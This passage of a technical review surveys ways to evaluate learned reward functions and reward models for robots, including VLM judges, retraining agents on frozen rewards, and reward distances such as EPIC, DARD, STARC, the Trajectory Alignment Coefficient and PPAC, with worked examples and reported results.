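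Most public robot recordings show successes, so the dataset needed artificial failures. Some were made by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a success if that was the instruction, but only a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf. Others were made by cutting the video short. GPT-5 mini planned the new instructions, a second model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini then rejected any that didn't fit their scores. The test set also includes 1,000 clips from trials that people had scored. People checked every test example and removed those with unjustified scores, leaving 2,831 examples in the benchmark.

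RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues had trained on data produced in the same way, was the most accurate of the 22 models compared. Its scores were off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.81 for the larger GPT-5. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage, because the human check removed bad labels but could not restore good examples that GPT-5 mini had wrongly rejected. But that doesn't explain its lead over GPT-5, which was even larger on the clips that people had scored, where the errors were 0.86 and 1.03.

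Lee and colleagues then asked whether more accurate models train better robots. On three simulated tasks, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the resulting policy was 0.83. But the models were versions of one model at different stages of its training, so this doesn't show how well accuracy would predict the ranking of unrelated models. They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks with different sources of reward:

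| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, apparently of a single trained policy. On both tasks, the model with the smaller benchmark error produced the policy with the higher success rate. With only two models, though, the benchmark ranking and the success-rate ranking would match half the time by chance.

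Accuracy on one benchmark may not carry over to another either. In tests by Navasardyan and colleagues, RoboReward 8B had a balanced accuracy of 0.62, below the 0.68 of the general model it was built from. Even on 100 clips from RoboReward's own benchmark, it reached only 0.71, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.86. These tests required a yes or no instead of a score from 1 to 5. A model whose scores are close to the correct ones on average can still often mistake failure for success, or success for failure.

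Zhang and colleagues add in their survey that an accurate progress model may still be too slow or too noisy to train a robot. They also warn that a model can produce plausible, steadily rising scores while ignoring the instruction. RoboReward tests for this by changing the instruction for the same video, which should change the score. Zhang and colleagues also recommend testing whether a model can decline to answer when the footage is inconclusive.

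### When the judge shares a model with the reward

Using the same VLM to guide the search for a reward and to judge the result is circular, as it is with human raters. Suppose the VLM wrongly approves one failing robot in ten because of how the robot looks on camera. If a search tries 20 rewards and all 20 robots fail, there is an 88% chance that the VLM approves at least one, and the search will keep that robot's reward. The same VLM will probably approve the robot again in the final evaluation, for the same reason. A judge with the same error rate but unrelated errors would have only a 10% chance of approving it.

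Choosing a judge from another company helps, but some shared errors remain. Navasardyan and colleagues report how much the errors of each pair of judges overlap, which lets us estimate how often both are wrong on the same attempt. By this estimate, two sizes of Qwen3-VL are both wrong on about 19% of attempts, compared with 11% if their errors were independent. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, are both wrong on about 12%, compared with 9% if independent. A majority vote of the three strongest judges scored 0.78, only slightly above the 0.76 of the best one alone.

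In the Gran Turismo study, GPT-4o wrote the rewards and GPT-4.1 chose among the agents. Both are OpenAI models, and if they shared an error about what counts as good sportsmanship, the search would have favoured agents that fit that error. The final results, however, were measured in the races and did not depend on either model.

Two models can also be linked in a less obvious way, through training labels. About a fifth of Chen's training recordings had labels from GPT-6 Astra and other large models. The test labels didn't come from these models, so the comparison with Astra is fair. But a team that trained a robot with Chen's model and then used Astra to judge the robot would not get an independent judgment.

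A team can avoid much of this by letting a VLM guide the search and asking people to judge only the finished robots. In the Gran Turismo study, pairing up one agent from each of the ten searches would give 45 pairs, few enough for a small panel to judge all of them.

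## Can the reward function itself be tested, apart from one trained policy?

When people or VLMs judge a trained robot, they are judging one policy from one training run, and the reward may have a flaw that this run didn't expose. Suppose a humanoid is rewarded for forward speed, and the simulator lets it slide on its knees faster than it can run. The robot will look fine if training stops once it runs well, but it may learn to slide if it trains for longer on the same reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, cite earlier experiments in which more capable agents sometimes earned more of a flawed reward while doing worse on the true one.

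A reward may also work only for the agent that developed alongside it. In Christiano and colleagues' method, raters choose between clips of the agent's behaviour, their choices are used to correct the reward, and the agent trains on the corrected version. The corrections therefore mainly cover behaviour that this agent tried.

### Training new agents on the same reward

McKinney and colleagues tested for this by freezing learned rewards and training new agents on them from scratch. Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. Each reward was learned from 2,000 comparisons between pairs of clips, made by a program that used the true reward with some random errors. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of eight million steps. For each setting,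 they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

Longer training made the original agents better but the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues chart the returns but don't report averages. They suspect the clips were the cause. In a run of eight million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, so the reward model had few examples of anything between flailing and running. A new agent starts by flailing, so it needs guidance in that range. Extra training did no comparable harm in a small grid world.

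Another experiment used a grid with an inner and an outer room, joined by a narrow doorway. The true reward favoured staying in the inner room. Since the original agents rarely entered the outer room, the learned reward there was mostly guesswork, and some cells got very high values by accident. Some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The researchers calculated the new policies directly from the learned reward instead of training them, so they could rule out poor training as the cause.

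Averaging five separately trained reward models solved the problem because their extreme guesses partly cancelled out. All the new agents then did at least as well as the originals. The original agents had done about equally well with one reward model or five, so watching them would not have revealed the benefit of averaging.

Without a true reward, the expert-tuned score and human raters are still needed to judge the new agents. But the learned reward can help explain why a new agent behaves quite differently from the original. If the new agent earns just as much under the learned reward, the reward doesn't single out the intended behaviour. If the new agent earns much less, its training may have fallen short.

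Training robots from scratch on a finished reward, as in Eureka, is a basic test of the reward itself. A harder test would change the learning algorithm or the robots' surroundings.

### Similar weights, different behaviour

When researchers have a reference reward, they can compare the learned reward with it directly. Many rewards in robotics are weighted sums of features, and *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows how the obvious method, comparing the weights, can mislead.

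In their example, a user wants a vehicle to take a short path and to drive smoothly, and gives each a weight of 0.5. Estimate A has weights of 0.4 for a short path and 0.6 for smoothness, and estimate B has the reverse. Both are equally close to the user's weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). The table shows how many points the resulting paths cost the user on trips to two destinations:

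| Weights used to plan the path | Cost of first trip | Cost of second trip |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 5.84 | 3.39 |
| Estimate A | 5.92 | 3.56 |
| Estimate B | 6.36 | 3.39 |

On the first trip B is clearly worse, and on the second it is as good as the user's own weights. A researcher who tested only one trip would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that, in the worst case, similar weights can lead to arbitrarily large losses, and that good results in one setting guarantee nothing about another.

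Wilde and Alonso-Mora also checked how often such problems arise in three simulated tasks. The similarity between the estimated and true weights had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.45 with the reward earned by the resulting behaviour. Results in one setting predicted results in another fairly well for a robot arm serving drinks (0.80), but not for two driving tasks (0.44 and 0.48). The estimated weights were random rather than learned. Learned weights would usually be closer to the true ones, so the figures don't show how often published results mislead. They suggest testing in several settings, perhaps chosen to be difficult.

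### EPIC, step by step

Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions by the values each gives to the same steps, rather than by their weights. Their distance measure, *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), ignores differences that cannot affect which policy is best.

One such difference is *potential shaping*. Designers often give an agent points for getting closer to the goal and take them away again when it retreats. Formally, they add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. This can speed up training, but it leaves the best policies unchanged. EPIC removes it by replacing each reward with

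$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and moving to a random state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m(s)$ over random states. Shaping changes both the step's reward and these averages, and the changes cancel out.

Suppose a robot moves among positions 0, 1 and 2, with the goal at 2 and no discounting. Reward A pays one point whenever a step ends at the goal. Reward B does too, but also adds one point for each position the robot moves forward and subtracts one for each position it moves back. Under B, the average reward for jumping to a random position is 4/3 from position 0, 1/3 from position 1 and −2/3 from position 2, and the overall average is 1/3. To adjust the reward of 1 for the step from 0 to 1, we add the average from position 1, then subtract the average from position 0 and the overall average,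 which gives 1 + 1/3 − 4/3 − 1/3 = −1/3.

| Step | Reward A | Reward B | A without shaping | B without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 to 0 | 0 | −2 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Next, EPIC normalises both sets of values to the same average and spread, so that doubling a reward makes no difference. Finally, it takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between them and converts it to a distance:

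$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards such as A and B, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

EPIC can detect differences between rewards that don't show up in a robot's behaviour. Gleave and colleagues give two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. If the robot always moves as intended, both rewards lead to the same route. If it sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85.

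Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts behaviour, using a maze in which an agent must get around a wall. They learned rewards by several methods, including adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and an agent together. They then trained new agents on each reward, in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. Scores closer to zero are better.

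| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, mixed steps | Score, same maze | Score, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

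The agents that AIRL had trained together with its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the same maze, about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Judged by those agents, both rewards would have seemed good. But the new agents failed badly, as expected from the large distances.

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to fool EPIC. It matches the true reward except at one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent moving at random rarely reaches that spot, so the EPIC distance between the two rewards was tiny when computed on random steps. Mixing in an expert's steps exposed the flaw, because the expert often got around the wall and the random moves then led away from the goal. EPIC can detect a flaw only if it appears in the sampled steps, and the same is true of tests based on rollouts.

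Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

$\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward's values, and $K$ is large if the best policies often take steps that the sample rarely includes. The loss must shrink to zero as the distance does, but the upper limit on the loss is very loose. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $K$ at 1, a distance of 0.1 allows a loss of 160 times $\lVert R\rVert_2$, while an agent that earned $\lVert R\rVert_2$ on every step would collect only 100 times that amount in total.

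### What DARD and STARC change

EPIC's averages include jumps between random states. For a humanoid, they might include a single step from lying on its back to a full sprint, where a learned reward's value is guesswork. In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues proposed the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD), which uses the simulator's own transitions in these averages. But in *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show that impossible steps can still affect DARD. They construct two rewards that are zero on every possible step and differ only on impossible ones. The DARD distance between them is above zero, even though no agent could ever encounter the difference. Wulfe and colleagues also gave no limit on the loss from optimising a reward at a given distance.

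STARC, short for *Standardised Reward Comparison*, is a family of distances that removes another harmless difference. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Paying two points for one outcome and nothing for the other gives the same expected reward as paying one point for each. STARC treats the two rewards as equal. One version replaces each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

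where $S'$ is the random outcome of action $a$ in state $s$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward that some fixed policy, such as random movement, would expect from $s$. STARC then divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss from trusting the learned reward $R_2$ instead of the true reward $R_1$. If $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

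$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1, R_2)$$

Here $J_1$ is the expected return under the true reward, $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant. If $U$ were 2 and the distance 0.05, switching to a policy that the learned reward prefers could lower the expected true return by at most 10% of the gap between the best and worst policies. The worst-case loss also has a lower limit, because for any distance above zero, some pair of policies produces a loss in proportion to that distance. EPIC guarantees neither limit when the loss is measured against this gap. The proofs cover only environments with a finite number of states and actions, which excludes most robots.

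Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance and 0.87 for a better variant.

The results were much noisier in a simulated robot arm, where the distance had to be estimated from samples. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. For the true reward and its exact opposite, the estimate was 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order, so they could help a team choose between rewards, but a single estimate would be hard to interpret.

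All three distances need a reference reward, and a team that wants a robot to move like a spider doesn't have one. The team could use an expert-tuned score as the reference, but a small distance would then show only that the learned reward resembles that score. If the score wrongly ranks a fast hop above a slow jog, a learned reward that ranks them correctly will be further from the reference than one that copies the mistake.

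Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another when there is no reference reward. If several methods produce similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be right. This is reasonable if the methods make unrelated errors, but rewards learned from the same short clip may share a mistake.

### Good rewards that don't resemble the expert's

A reward also doesn't need to resemble an expert's to succeed. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few that correlated negatively still produced better robots. In the Gran Turismo study, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues compared the rewards from their full system with the one experts had refined for GT Sophy. The correlation between a reward's resemblance to Sophy's and its agent's finishing place was −0.177. First place counts as 0, so agents with more Sophy-like rewards finished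 slightly better, but resemblance accounted for only about 3% of the variation in finishing place. These agents had completed only a fifth of the full training.

The Eureka and Gran Turismo figures compare rewards without removing shaping, so harmless differences may have made the rewards look less alike. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found almost no relation between how close the rewards were and success, even with a distance that Gleave and colleagues had proposed.

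These results are compatible with the proofs. A very small STARC distance is reassuring, but a large one doesn't show that the reward will fail. A large distance means that the two rewards disagree badly about some pair of policies, and training may never produce either of them.

It is less clear how small the distance must be. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues adjusted only the weights of the rewards from two unsuccessful searches until both correlated almost perfectly with their best agent's reward, then trained new agents on them. One adjusted reward produced a better agent, while the other led to better finishing places but more collisions than expected from the best agent's reward. Collisions take up little of a race, so two rewards can differ on them and still match at nearly every moment of driving.

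### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient replaces the reference reward with a person's ranking of rollouts. Suppose a person ranks five rollouts of a running humanoid, which gives ten pairs. The learned reward puts seven pairs in the same order as the person and two in the opposite order, and gives equal returns to the last pair. The coefficient is

$$\frac{7-2}{\sqrt{(7+2+1)(7+2+0)}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 0.53$$

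If the reward had put the tied pair in the right order, the coefficient would be 0.60, and in the wrong order 0.40.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping cannot change the coefficient if the rollouts in each pair start from the same kinds of state. If one rollout starts with the robot upright and the other with it lying down, shaping can reverse their ranking.

The coefficient can also cover risk, which individual rollouts don't show. In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, the reward ranks a successful drive, a parked car and a crash correctly, which gives a coefficient of 1. When a person adds a car that crashes on one drive in ten and ranks it below the parked car, the coefficient falls to 0.67, because the reward ranks the risky car above the parked one.

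In a 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the grid world with food and water. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it, and they found the work less demanding when they had it. Participants believed that a domain expert had ranked the 12 rollouts used to compute the coefficient, but the researchers had generated the ranking from the task's own performance measure, which they also used to decide which reward was better. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people use a perfectly accurate ranking, whereas a real expert's ranking would contain errors.

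The 2026 lunar-lander study by Muslimani, Du and colleagues used real human judgements, though all 148 came from one of the researchers. The outcome measure, how often the trained agent landed on the pad, was separate from these judgements. The participants knew that landing there was the priority, and those who saw the coefficient designed much better rewards.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues then had a program learn the weights from the same 148 judgements by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, against 50% for the usual method of learning from preferences. That difference could easily be due to chance. Agents trained on the task's standard reward landed on the pad 100% of the time.

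The coefficient also needs enough preferences to be reliable. In the Gran Turismo study, the search used it to discard half of the candidate rewards before training. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues later pooled 400 preferences from all ten searches and tested how well the coefficient predicted which of two rewards would produce the preferred agent. It was clearly better than guessing only once it had about 100 preferences. Each search collected ten per round and so had at most 30 when it last used the coefficient, and the researchers doubt that the filter helped much.

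Even 100 may be too low, because the researchers tested the predictions on all 400 preferences, including those used to calculate the coefficient. An agent usually earns more than its rivals under the reward it trained on, so the judge's preference for agent A over agent B tends to raise the coefficient of A's reward and lower that of B's. The coefficient therefore partly contains the result it is supposed to predict, which a search deciding what to train next doesn't have. The preferences also came from a VLM, so the coefficient predicted the VLM's choices, not people's.

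### A ranking generated from demonstrations

The *Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient* (PPAC), published in 2026, is meant to need neither a true reward nor any training on the reward under test. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, start from pairs of rollouts in which someone has preferred one to the other. A program then takes these steps:

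1. It imitates the rejected rollouts to get a poor starting policy.
2. It uses the preferred rollouts to estimate how valuable each action is.
3. It shifts the poor policy towards the more valuable actions, a little at a time, and saves the versions along the way.
4. It runs each saved policy and adds up the rewards it earns under the reward being tested.

Each saved policy should be better than the one before, so a good reward should rank them in that order. PPAC is the average rank correlation between the order in which the policies were saved and the reward's ranking. If a reward swaps the last two of five policies but ranks the rest correctly, the correlation is 0.9. Wang and colleagues report that PPAC outperformed existing measures in grid worlds and on a continuous control task.

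PPAC avoids training on each candidate reward, but it still has to train the sequence of policies. It does this only once, which saves a team with 80 rewards to compare a lot of training.

The assumptions are a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues assume that every preferred rollout comes from a single policy, and that this policy is the best possible under the unknown true reward. Robot ratings usually don't meet these assumptions. When raters compare a shuffling humanoid with one that falls over, they prefer the shuffle, and PPAC would treat shuffling as expert behaviour. A team could use only its best robot's rollouts as the preferred ones, but if that robot was trained on an expert-tuned score, PPAC would favour rewards that agree with that score.

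The proof that each policy improves on the last also requires accurate values for the expert's actions. Demonstrations show which actions the expert chose, but not how much worse the alternatives would have been. This ambiguity could put some of the intermediate policies in the wrong order. Ng and Russell found much the same ambiguity in inferring rewards.

Finally, all the policies form a single sequence from the rejected behaviour to the preferred one. If the rejected humanoid shuffles and the preferred one runs, the policies in between will probably mix shuffling and running. A reward that scored a two-footed hop even higher than running could still get a perfect PPAC, because no policy in the sequence hops.
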